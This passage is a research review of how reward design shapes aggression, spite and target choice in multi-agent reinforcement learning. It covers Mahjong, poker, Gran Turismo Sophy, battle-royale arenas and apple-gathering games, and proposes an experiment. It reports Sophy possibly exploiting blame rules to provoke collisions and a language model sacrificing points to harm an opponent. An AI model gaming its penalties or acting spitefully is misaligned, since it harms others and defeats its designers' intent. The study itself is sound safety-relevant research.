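In *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) still describe Suphx as the strongest program for Japanese Mahjong. They studied a different version, in which each round stands alone and players compete for points. In 557,056 games between copies of a competition-winning program, the player who moved first won 26.2% of the time and the player who moved last won 22.5%. Seating alone can therefore matter as much as the gap between good and mediocre agents, so any comparison of which opponents agents beat has to rotate the seats.

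Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Improvement with Style-Specific Demonstrations*, trained agents for the same version with these rewards at the end of a round:

| Result for the agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wins with a tile it drew | 0.8 |
| Wins with a rival's discard | 0.6 |
| Loses, but someone else supplied the winning tile or the winner drew it | −0.2 |
| Loses by discarding the winning tile | −0.5 |

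Dealing in always lowers an agent's reward by 0.3 more than letting another player do it, and the victim's total has no effect on the reward. An agent that plays well therefore has no reason to help anyone or to prefer one victim to another. The best agents won 51% of their games against the top-ranked program on the Botzone platform, compared with 44% for the program whose games they had learned from.

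*Text Is the Bottleneck* (2026) tested small language models against three copies of Mortal, a strong Mahjong program. The models' average place was about 3.0, while a player equal to Mortal would average 2.5. The experimenters also scored the results with 90 points for first place, 45 for second, 0 for third and −135 for fourth. This sometimes ranked the models differently than average place did. One model came first more often than others, but it lost more points from its extra last places than it gained from its extra wins.

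An agent that finishes first in half its games and last in the other half has an average place of 2.5 and loses an average of 22.5 points per game. An agent that alternates between second and third has the same average place but gains an average of 22.5 points per game. A reward based on average place would score the two styles equally, while one based on points would strongly favour the cautious style.

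*Mahjax* (2026), a fast Mahjong simulator, offers games of one round, up to four rounds or up to eight. According to its documentation, the longest games call for players to defend their rank and cooperate temporarily. Training the same agent in one-round and eight-round games would directly test whether leaders learn to help harmless rivals.

### Who gains when a poker player goes out

Poker tournaments also test placement rewards, and the calculations for them are more complete. *Computing an Approximate Jam/Fold Equilibrium for 3-player No-Limit Texas Hold'em Tournaments* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2008) gives an example with three players left and prizes of $50, $30 and $20. The leader has 5,000 chips, player A has 4,900 and the third player has 100. The third player folds, and the leader bets everything. A has an even chance of winning the hand if it calls.

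In a cash game, calling and folding would be equally good for A. In the tournament, folding is better. The third player will soon be out, so A can expect to come first or second with equal probability, which is worth $40. If A calls, it will almost certainly come first if it wins the hand and third if it loses, which averages $35. The other players' expected prizes follow from the same assumptions:

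| | A folds | A calls |
|---|---|---|
| Leader (5,000 chips) | $40 | $37.50 |
| A (4,900 chips) | $40 | $35 |
| Third player (100 chips) | $20 | $27.50 |

The fight costs both strong players money, and all of it goes to the weak player who stayed out.

A would also gain very little by eliminating the weak player, who will almost certainly finish third anyway. In the chip-share model that Gilbert studied, A's expected prize is $39.65 before the hand. It rises to $40.00 if A wins the weak player's last 100 chips and to $39.80 if the leader wins them, so the elimination is worth at most 35 cents to A. This fits the earlier prediction that a good player under a placement reward leaves such rivals alone.

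Ganzfried and Sandholm then computed strategies for a whole three-player endgame with 13,500 chips and blinds of 300 and 600, in which players could only bet everything or fold. For each of 946 divisions of the chips, the program repeatedly found each player's best reply to the others' average past play, a method called fictitious play. It then used the results to update the value of every division and repeated the whole process. The next table shows how often players with equal stacks bet everything in the tournament and in a single hand played for chips.

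| Decision | Tournament | Single hand for chips |
|---|---|---|
| First player bets everything | 37.6% | 35.5% |
| Small blind bets everything after a fold | 65.2% | 63.3% |
| Small blind calls the first player | 8.8% | 23.4% |
| Big blind calls the first player after the small blind folds | 14.5% | 30.8% |
| Big blind calls the small blind | 27.3% | 46.6% |
| Big blind calls both others | 2.1% | 19.7% |

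Players attack about as often in the tournament, but they call much less often. As in the earlier coin-toss example, an even all-in fight lowers both players' expected prizes and raises the bystander's. With these prizes, and ignoring the blinds, the chip-share model implies that a caller needs to win about 57% of the time to break even. The effect is strongest when two players have already bet everything, because the third can fold and be nearly sure of at least second place. A placement reward therefore discourages fights more than it discourages attacks on players who are likely to back down.

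These strategies came from a calculation, and agents learning by trial and error may not find them. In a follow-up, *Computing Equilibria in Multiplayer Stochastic Games of Imperfect Information*, Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that their first method can converge on strategies that are not an equilibrium. But they also found that departing from the strategies they had calculated would gain a player less than 5 cents out of the $100 in prizes.

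### Gran Turismo Sophy

In racing, a driver can hurt a rival directly by hitting their car. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, trained an agent called Sophy for Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation racing game. Ten times a second, Sophy chooses how hard to accelerate or brake and how far to steer.

Sophy's main reward was for progress, measured in metres along the track. With this reward alone, Sophy learned to follow a fast opponent instead of overtaking, since following earned plenty of reward without the risk of a crash. The researchers therefore added a passing reward proportional to the distance Sophy gained on each nearby car. Sophy lost reward in the same proportion when another car gained on it.

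Wurman and colleagues' matches awarded points by finishing place, from 10 for first to 1 for eighth, but these points weren't part of the training reward. The passing reward resembles a placement reward because it covers only nearby cars, but it also rewards changes in distance that don't change anyone's place. If a car 10 metres behind Sophy spins and drops to 30 metres behind, Sophy is rewarded for the extra 20 metres, provided that the car stays within range. A true placement reward would make the spin valuable only if that car might otherwise have overtaken Sophy later. Without other rules, the passing reward gives an agent a reason to hit any nearby car.

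Sophy also passed rivals when it didn't need to. When a driver breaks the rules, the game later forces that driver's car to slow down. Wurman and colleagues report that Sophy aggressively tried to pass cars with such a penalty pending, whereas a strategic human might wait and pass easily once those cars slowed. The passing reward may have encouraged this. Sophy was rewarded for the metres it gained on a rival, and later rewards counted for less, so gaining the same metres sooner was worth more. Sophy also took the first chance to pass on a straight, sometimes leaving its rival enough room to pass it back.

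### Penalties for collisions

Human stewards in Gran Turismo races accept some accidental contact but penalise drivers for causing unfair collisions. Sophy received data from the game on when two cars had touched, but not on who was to blame, so Wurman and colleagues wrote rules to estimate the blame. As they tried to make these rules more accurate, the stewards and test drivers judged that the trained agents had become much too aggressive.

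They don't explain why. One likely reason is that an agent penalised only for collisions that count as its fault can still benefit from the others. It may learn to put its car where a collision is likely and would count as the other driver's fault.

For the final version, the researchers penalised Sophy for every collision, whoever caused it, and added extra penalties for contact that stewards would probably consider unacceptable. When they trained agents without parts of these penalties, the agents drove notably more aggressively in seven-lap races between two teams of four. The researchers counted "questionable collisions", a rough measure of contact that might bring a race penalty. The stewards and test drivers judged these agents much too unsportsmanlike.

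Sophy's training opponents also affected how it raced, even with the reward unchanged. It became too aggressive when it trained only against the game's built-in drivers, which are relatively slow, and less competitive when it trained against aggressive opponents. Racing only against copies of itself didn't prepare it for people, who brake slightly earlier than Sophy does in difficult corners. An agent that isn't used to this runs into the back of them. Wurman and colleagues settled on a mixture of earlier agents and built-in drivers.

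In July 2021, a team of four top human drivers beat four copies of Sophy by 86 points to 70. After changes to the training, the network and the opponents, Sophy won the October rematch by 104 to 52. On the last track, it still received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings.

An agent that isn't penalized for contact has no reason to avoid it, so it may hit other cars simply because they are in the way, not to attack them. To distinguish attacks from carelessness, one could compare how often Sophy hits close rivals with how often it hits cars that are a lap behind and can't affect its place. Wurman and colleagues' main text reports the number of questionable collisions but not which cars Sophy hit.

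Other Gran Turismo agents have used similar penalties. In *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a single setting controls the balance between aggressive overtaking and avoiding collisions. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7* (2025) combines a reward for overtaking with two collision penalties. One is the square of the difference in speed between the cars, so it is 25 times as large at a difference of 10 metres per second as at 2. That penalty alone would be very small for a gentle push, but the other is a fixed amount for any contact.

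*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used software instead of people to write the reward functions. The generated rewards covered the same categories as Sophy's: progress, passing, staying on the track and avoiding collisions.

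## Experiments that change the reward and keep the game

Agents that scored points for kills in Doom fired at almost anyone, while agents in Pommerman often learned to sit still. But the two games also differ in their weapons, their maps and whether dead players return, so comparing them can't show how much the reward matters. A few researchers have varied the reward within a single game, but most of their games had only two players or two teams.

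### Fanti's survival arena

*Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023) describes a small battle-royale arena from a 2022 master's thesis. The agents are circles that push themselves around a walled room. Each has health and a short melee weapon that damages whatever it touches. Attacking is a separate yes-or-no choice at every step, so an agent can move and attack at the same time. Healing items on the floor add health with no upper limit. Some variants also contain breakable boxes. A circular safe zone shrinks in stages until it disappears, and agents outside it steadily lose health.

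An agent's reward at each step is the sum of three parts:

- a fixed amount for being alive, or a different amount for being dead
- a bonus for each rival it kills on that step
- a penalty if it dies on that step

Fanti trained agents for 10 million steps in each of four variants:

| Variant | Alive, per step | Dead, per step | Each kill | Own death | Episode ends when | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
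| Survival only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both agents are dead | No |
| Early end | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | One agent is left | No |
| Early end with boxes | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | One agent is left | Yes |
| Kill bonus | 1 | −1 | 100 | −100 | One agent is left | Yes |

Fanti calls all four variants free-for-alls, but each had only two agents, so these experiments can't show how agents choose among rivals.

Fanti plotted the number of kills per episode and watched the trained agents play. In the survival-only variant, the agents didn't seek each other out, but they almost always attacked when the other came within range. This variant had the most kills, though still fewer than one per episode. In both early-end variants, the agents learned to avoid attacking each other, and kills nearly disappeared. In the early-end variant without boxes, they attacked constantly when the rival was out of range and almost stopped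 when it approached. In the one with boxes, they attacked only when a box was in range. In the kill-bonus variant, kills rose slowly during training but stayed close to zero.

### When a kill ends the killer's income

The survival-only and early-end variants both gave agents a reward of 1 for each step they stayed alive. The important difference was that the killer kept receiving this reward after a kill in the survival-only variant, whereas a kill in the early-end variants ended the episode and stopped the rewards for both killer and victim.

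Fanti used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward of 1 per step forever would have a discounted value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An agent that killed its rival early in a long episode therefore gave up nearly 100 in discounted reward and received no reward for the kill. The penalty of −1 per step for being dead hardly mattered, because the episode ended as soon as one of the two agents died.

The early-end rule also made self-defence useless. An agent's income stopped whether it killed its rival or its rival killed it, and the two results differed by only about 1 point. Both agents did best if neither attacked.

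This peace probably depends on there being only two agents. With five agents under the same rule, only the fourth kill would end the episode and the killer's income. Fanti also trained teams of two against two, and the results fit this explanation. In the team versions of the early-end variants, the episode continued until only one team was left, so killing the first of two opponents didn't stop the killer's income. The agents in these versions almost always attacked opponents in range. Fanti suggests a different explanation, that a team loses little when one member dies because teammates share their reward. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

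### An even fight for 100 points

One might expect a bonus of 100 to produce a lot of fighting, since it equals 100 steps of survival. But dying cost 100 as well, so an even fight was worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0.

Suppose two agents have 200 steps left if they avoid each other, and each is then equally likely to die first, outside the safe zone. The discounted income from those steps is 100 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) = 86.6. The risk of dying first subtracts 0.5 × 100 × 0.99²⁰⁰ = 6.7. Avoiding each other is therefore worth about 80, and an agent should attack only if it has at least a 90% chance of winning.

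Near the end of the episode, an agent has less reward left to lose. With 40 steps left, waiting is worth about zero, so an even fight is as good as avoiding one. A good player would therefore avoid its rival for most of the episode and then be willing to fight. Fanti also notes that surviving as long as possible before going after the kill reward may be a good strategy.

The trained agents didn't do this reliably. In some episodes one killed the other early, in some they never interacted, and in others they died because they didn't stay in the safe zone. They also used far fewer healing items than agents in the other variants. So good judgement about fights can't fully explain their restraint. Kills were still rising slowly when training stopped at 10 million steps, a small amount compared with the work Fanti was building on.

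Fanti proposes a larger bonus for kills. If the penalty for dying stayed at 100, a bonus above 300 would make an even fight worth more than 100, the most that survival income can be worth. Raising the bonus and the penalty together would leave an even fight worth zero.

### Attacks that earned nothing

The attacks in the survival-only variant are harder to explain. Killing the rival earned no reward, and yet the agents attacked almost whenever they could. There are at least four explanations that don't involve a preference for harm:

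| Explanation | What fits it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking costs nothing | An agent can attack without slowing down | Charge a little health for each attack |
| The rival may strike first | The rival runs on the same network and also attacks at close range | Disable the rival's weapon |
| Fewer agents leave more healing items | Every item adds health, however healthy the agent is | Give each agent its own items |
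| The policy still acts at random | It draws each action from a set of probabilities | Always take the most probable action |

Randomness alone is the weakest of these explanations. An agent that attacked at random would do so about as often with nobody in range as with someone in range, and there is no reason to expect its rate to be close to 100%. Fanti doesn't report how often the survival-only agents attacked empty space, so we can't compare the two rates.

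Attacking didn't reduce the agents' reward, which explains why training didn't remove the attacks but not why they became so common. If attacking made no difference to reward, training wouldn't consistently raise or lower its probability, although the probability could still drift by chance or as a side effect of other learning.

Healing items probably gave the agents only a weak reason to kill rivals early in a long episode. If an agent expects to live another 500 steps and its rival's share of the items would add 50 more, those extra steps are so far away that discounting reduces their present value to 0.26. Extra steps would be worth much more near the end, when the safe zone has almost disappeared and each item keeps an agent alive a little longer.

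A rival that attacks at close range, however, can quickly stop the agent from collecting any more reward. Self-defence is therefore probably the strongest explanation for the agent's attacks, and it helped that attacking carried no penalty. In Kehagias's duel, too, constant shooting becomes the better choice once the opponent shoots even occasionally. But the self-defence explanation is partly circular, since the rival was dangerous only because it had also learned to attack.

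Attacks on the rival disappeared in the early-end variants, but this doesn't settle the matter, because ending the episode removed the value of self-defence and extra healing items and also discouraged killing.

The survival-only agents didn't go looking for each other and attacked only rivals that were already close. This suggests that a kill was worth little to them, because an agent with a strong reason to kill, whether for reward or for its own sake, should eventually learn to search for victims.

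### Fighting over apples

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) changed how much an attack was worth without changing the reward formula. In their game, Gathering, two players collect apples for 1 point each and can fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove a player from the game for a set number of steps. The removal itself doesn't change either player's score.

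The researchers varied how long an apple took to grow back and how long a player stayed out after two hits. They trained the players separately for 40 million steps in each setting and measured how often the players fired per unit of time that both were in play. The players fired more when apples were scarcer or when a removed player stayed out longer.

Whether an agent gains by attacking its rival depends on how scarce apples are and how long the rival stays away. Suppose *a* apples grow back per step and one agent can collect at most *c* of them. If apples are scarce enough for one agent to collect them all (*a* ≤ *c*), each gets *a*/2 per step while both are playing. Removing the rival for *N* steps therefore gains the attacker an extra *N* × *a*/2 apples. If the attack takes *k* steps away from collecting, the attacker gives up *k* × *a*/2 apples, so it gains overall when the rival stays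 away for longer than the attack takes (*N* > *k*).

If apples grow back so fast that both agents can collect as many as they are able to (a is at least 2c), an agent gains nothing by removing its rival. Leibo and colleagues give the same explanation for why even far-sighted agents didn't learn to attack when apples were very plentiful.

Random exploration probably doesn't explain the results. The agents chose at random among eight actions on every step at the start of training, and on 10% of steps at the end. Random firing would therefore have fallen from 12.5% of steps to 1.25%, but Leibo and colleagues report that when the rate of firing changed during learning, it almost always rose.

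The researchers then matched peaceful agents from the plentiful settings against aggressive agents from the scarce ones. Most of the resulting social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player did better by being aggressive whatever the other did, but both did better if neither was aggressive than if both were. Two aggressive players tended to take turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one had none.

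The amount of firing also depended on the agents themselves:

- A higher discount factor led to more firing, probably because the apples gained from an attack arrive later.
- Storing more past experience to learn from led to less firing. Leibo and colleagues think that practice helps an agent dodge more than it helps it aim.
- A larger neural network led to more firing. Collecting apples is possible while almost ignoring the rival, but hitting it requires the agent to track and aim at it.

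Leibo and colleagues report in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, their summary of the work, that the larger network was more aggressive at every level of scarcity they tried. So two agents with the same reward in the same game can attack at different rates because one is better able to learn how to attack.

The Gathering game comes close to testing whether agents spare harmless rivals. When apples were plentiful, a rival took nothing the agents could have used, and the agents fired less. But plentiful apples also left them nothing to gain from attacking, so we can't tell whether they fired less for that reason or because the rival was harmless.

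The measure is also limited because it counts shots rather than hits. One of the researchers' illustrations shows a player firing at the place where apples grow back. Some shots may have been meant to keep the rival away from the apples, while others may have missed by accident. The game had only two players, so nobody had to choose a target.

The layout of a game can also change how often agents attack. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) found that players in a berry-collecting game zapped one another more when walls confined them to separate quarters of the map. The walls made it harder to escape and forced neighbours to compete for the same berries. They probably also brought players into range more often, so more attacks doesn't by itself mean that the agents had become more willing to attack.

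### Setting the share of kills directly

In *UBCL*, Cilan and Özgövde (2025) went further and wrote the desired amount of killing into the reward. Their game had two teams of two players, who could not attack their teammates. Players scored by killing opponents or by collecting coins, which were safe and common, or diamonds, which lay near deadly moving characters.

Before each episode, every agent received a target style made up of six numbers. Three were the shares of its score that should come from coins, diamonds and kills. The others covered its total score, how much of the map it visited and how far it stayed from its teammate. The agent also saw its current style, which the game updated at every step. Its reward was

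r = λ × (previous distance to target − new distance to target) / size of target,

where each style is a point in six-dimensional space, the size of the target is its distance from zero, and λ was 10. An action earned a reward if it moved the agent's statistics towards the target and a penalty if it moved them away.

So the same kill can bring the agent a reward or a penalty, depending on its target. Suppose an agent has 60 points from coins and 40 from kills, ignoring any other sources, and can gain 25 more by killing an opponent. The kill would raise its kill share from 40% to 52%. That brings a reward of about 2.1 if the agent's target is 80%, but a penalty of about 1.9 if its target is 10%, even though the opponent is equally dangerous in both cases.

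A single network learned all the styles over nearly 200 million steps. Agents with a high kill target got most of their score from kills, and the results matched the targets more closely for the three score shares than for movement or distance from the teammate. This shows that the amount of killing can follow the reward closely when the reward specifies it. The demonstration is useful but unsurprising, since the agents were trained to reach a certain share of kills.

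Cilan and Özgövde trained another agent for the same length of time without the targets, with maximising its score as its only goal. It could score by killing, but it mainly collected diamonds, presumably because they earned it more points, even though collecting them was risky. In Fanti's arena, too, kills earned points but killing did not become the main strategy.

A kill share also differs from a kill rate. An agent that kills one opponent and collects nothing has a kill share of 100%, while one that kills ten and collects many diamonds may have a much lower share. The study doesn't report which of its two opponents each agent attacked, or whether agents preferred opponents with peaceful targets. Researchers could check this easily, because the same network can play rivals ranging from peaceful to aggressive.

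### Three agents and food for two

The experiment that comes closest to offering a choice among rivals puts three agents in Oasis, a simulated world described in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020). Agents earn a reward of 1 for every step they are alive and receive a large penalty when they die. Their health falls constantly unless they eat, and there is only enough food for two. They can attack one another, and a dead agent returns at the edge of the area after 100 steps.

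Two agents can do well by keeping the third away from the food, but they have to settle on which one to exclude and stick to that choice. Suppose Alice and Bob drive Eve away, but Bob gets hurt. When Eve returns with full health, Alice may have an incentive to join her against Bob. If the agents keep changing sides, all three die more often.

Baker compared ordinary selfish training with a method that gave agents random shares of one another's rewards. The shares changed from episode to episode, and each agent received only a noisy indication of them, so the agents had to judge from the others' behaviour who was on their side. The range of training situations still included the original selfish game, so Baker could test the agents in it without shared rewards.

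| | Ordinary selfish training | Training with random shared rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per episode | More | Fewer |
| Average reward | Lower | Higher |
| Largest share of deaths suffered by one agent | Close to one-third | Up to 90% |

The selfish agents died almost equally often. With the other method, two agents often teamed up to keep out the third. The rewards used in training therefore changed how the agents treated their rivals, although the game was the same. As in Hughes and colleagues' experiments with contracts, two agents did better once they could rely on each other, and the third did worse.

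All three agents had the same abilities and competed for the same food, so the excluded agent was no more of a threat than either of the others. Baker counted deaths, not attacks, and some of the deaths may have come from hunger after the other two agents blocked the way to the food. The experiment also didn't vary how dangerous each rival was. It shows that trained agents can concentrate harm on one rival, but not that they choose the most dangerous rival or the easiest target.

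### Measuring spite

To show that an agent harms others as an end in itself, researchers need a situation in which doing so leaves the agent worse off. In evolutionary game theory, according to *Parallels and promising directions* (2018), spite means accepting a loss to impose a larger one on someone else. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, instead calls an agent spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what others want.

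An agent that accepts a loss to hurt a rival is spiteful by the evolutionary definition, even if it does so to win a relative-score reward, but by Macé and colleagues' definition it may just be playing well. They also want agents to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour when this is useful, and they say that researchers still need good tests to distinguish such punishment from spite.

Behaviour during training may not show how agents would respond to an attack. Suppose that agents learn to keep the peace because each would punish any attack forever. Since nobody attacks, the punishment never takes place, and training never corrects it if it is too harsh. A test therefore has to include provocations that the agents rarely met in training, such as a rival that attacks once and then stops.

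*neuralFOMO* (2025) measured something similar in language models. In one example, Qwen-3-30B began by cooperating, but after an aggressive move by its opponent it gave up four points to lower the opponent's score. The model could see that it would lose points and had a cooperative option, so this is better evidence than a kill count would be of a willingness to lose points to harm an opponent. But the model may have been retaliating. It also learned much of its behaviour from human text, so the result is weak evidence about agents that learn only from a game's reward.

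### A test that separates threat from profit

In all these experiments, a rival's danger and the profit from attacking it either changed together or stayed fixed. A decisive experiment would vary them separately and let the agent choose its target. One version would put a learning agent in an arena with four scripted rivals:

| Rival | If attacks are a means to reward | If attacking is a habit left over from training | If harm is a goal |
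|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and carrying supplies | Attack if the danger removed and the supplies are worth the cost | Attack | Attack |
| Dangerous and carrying nothing | Attack if removing the danger is worth the cost | Attack | Attack |
| Harmless and carrying supplies | Attack if the supplies are worth the cost | Attack | Attack |
| Harmless and carrying nothing | Leave alone | Attack, but less often after more training | Keep attacking after more training |

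The harmless rivals would have no weapon and would eat from a food supply that nobody else could use. Researchers could check that they were harmless by removing them from the game and seeing whether the agent's reward changed. Under a last-survivor reward, a harmless rival would also have to die on its own before the end, because the agent couldn't win while it was alive. Under a kill reward, killing the rivals that carry nothing would have to earn no bonus.

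The agent must be able to tell the rivals apart, for example by colour. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) used a similar marking in another berry game, where a player that ate a poisonous berry changed colour in the other players' view. Players could also punish each other with a beam that reduced the user's reward and reduced the victim's much more. Markings like these let researchers count how often agents attack marked and unmarked players separately.

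The agent also needs a real option not to attack, and it must be able to choose its target, unlike in the main 2019 Neural MMO experiments. Each attack should use up a little of the agent's health or time. Otherwise, an agent indifferent to attacking could look hostile, as may have happened in Fanti's arena.

Researchers should count attacks per opportunity. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) provides a suitable definition, in which an agent has an opportunity to sanction another only when it is in range to zap it. If an agent attacks dangerous rivals 30 times in 60 opportunities and harmless ones 30 times in 300, the totals are equal but the rates are 50% and 10%. Using rates also corrects for agents that avoid one another, since an agent that seldom meets others will make few attacks, however readily it fires. *An Efficient Open World Environment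 for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) ran the same game with and without attacks between agents and recorded how often they could see one another.

The count should also separate unprovoked attacks from retaliation. *Gossip Agents* (2026) makes such a distinction in an apple-harvesting game. An agent that fires at a player in good standing loses standing with whoever sees it, while firing at a player with a bad reputation doesn't affect the shooter's own. The agents use this rule when forming opinions of one another, but researchers could use the same distinction to classify attacks.

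With exploration switched off, an agent always takes its policy's highest-rated action. This removes random attacks, but it can exaggerate small preferences, because an agent that attacks with a probability of 51% would then attack every time. Repeating the training from different random starting points would help distinguish a preference from indifference, since indifferent agents should end up attacking in some runs and not in others. If each run were equally likely to go either way, the chance that ten runs would all end with attacks is about 1 in 1,000.

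Researchers could then penalise attacks, raising the penalty step by step. An agent that was indifferent between attacking and not attacking should stop as soon as the penalty is noticeable, provided that it has time to learn the change. An agent that attacked to get supplies should stop when the penalty exceeds their value. If an agent kept attacking the harmless rival that carried nothing, even under a high penalty and after its behaviour had settled, the attacks would be much harder to explain by reward or unfinished learning.

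To isolate the reward's effect, researchers would repeat the experiment with each kind of reward, keeping the map, weapons and rivals the same. Scripted rivals are best for this because they stay equally dangerous, whereas the danger from self-play rivals would change with the reward.
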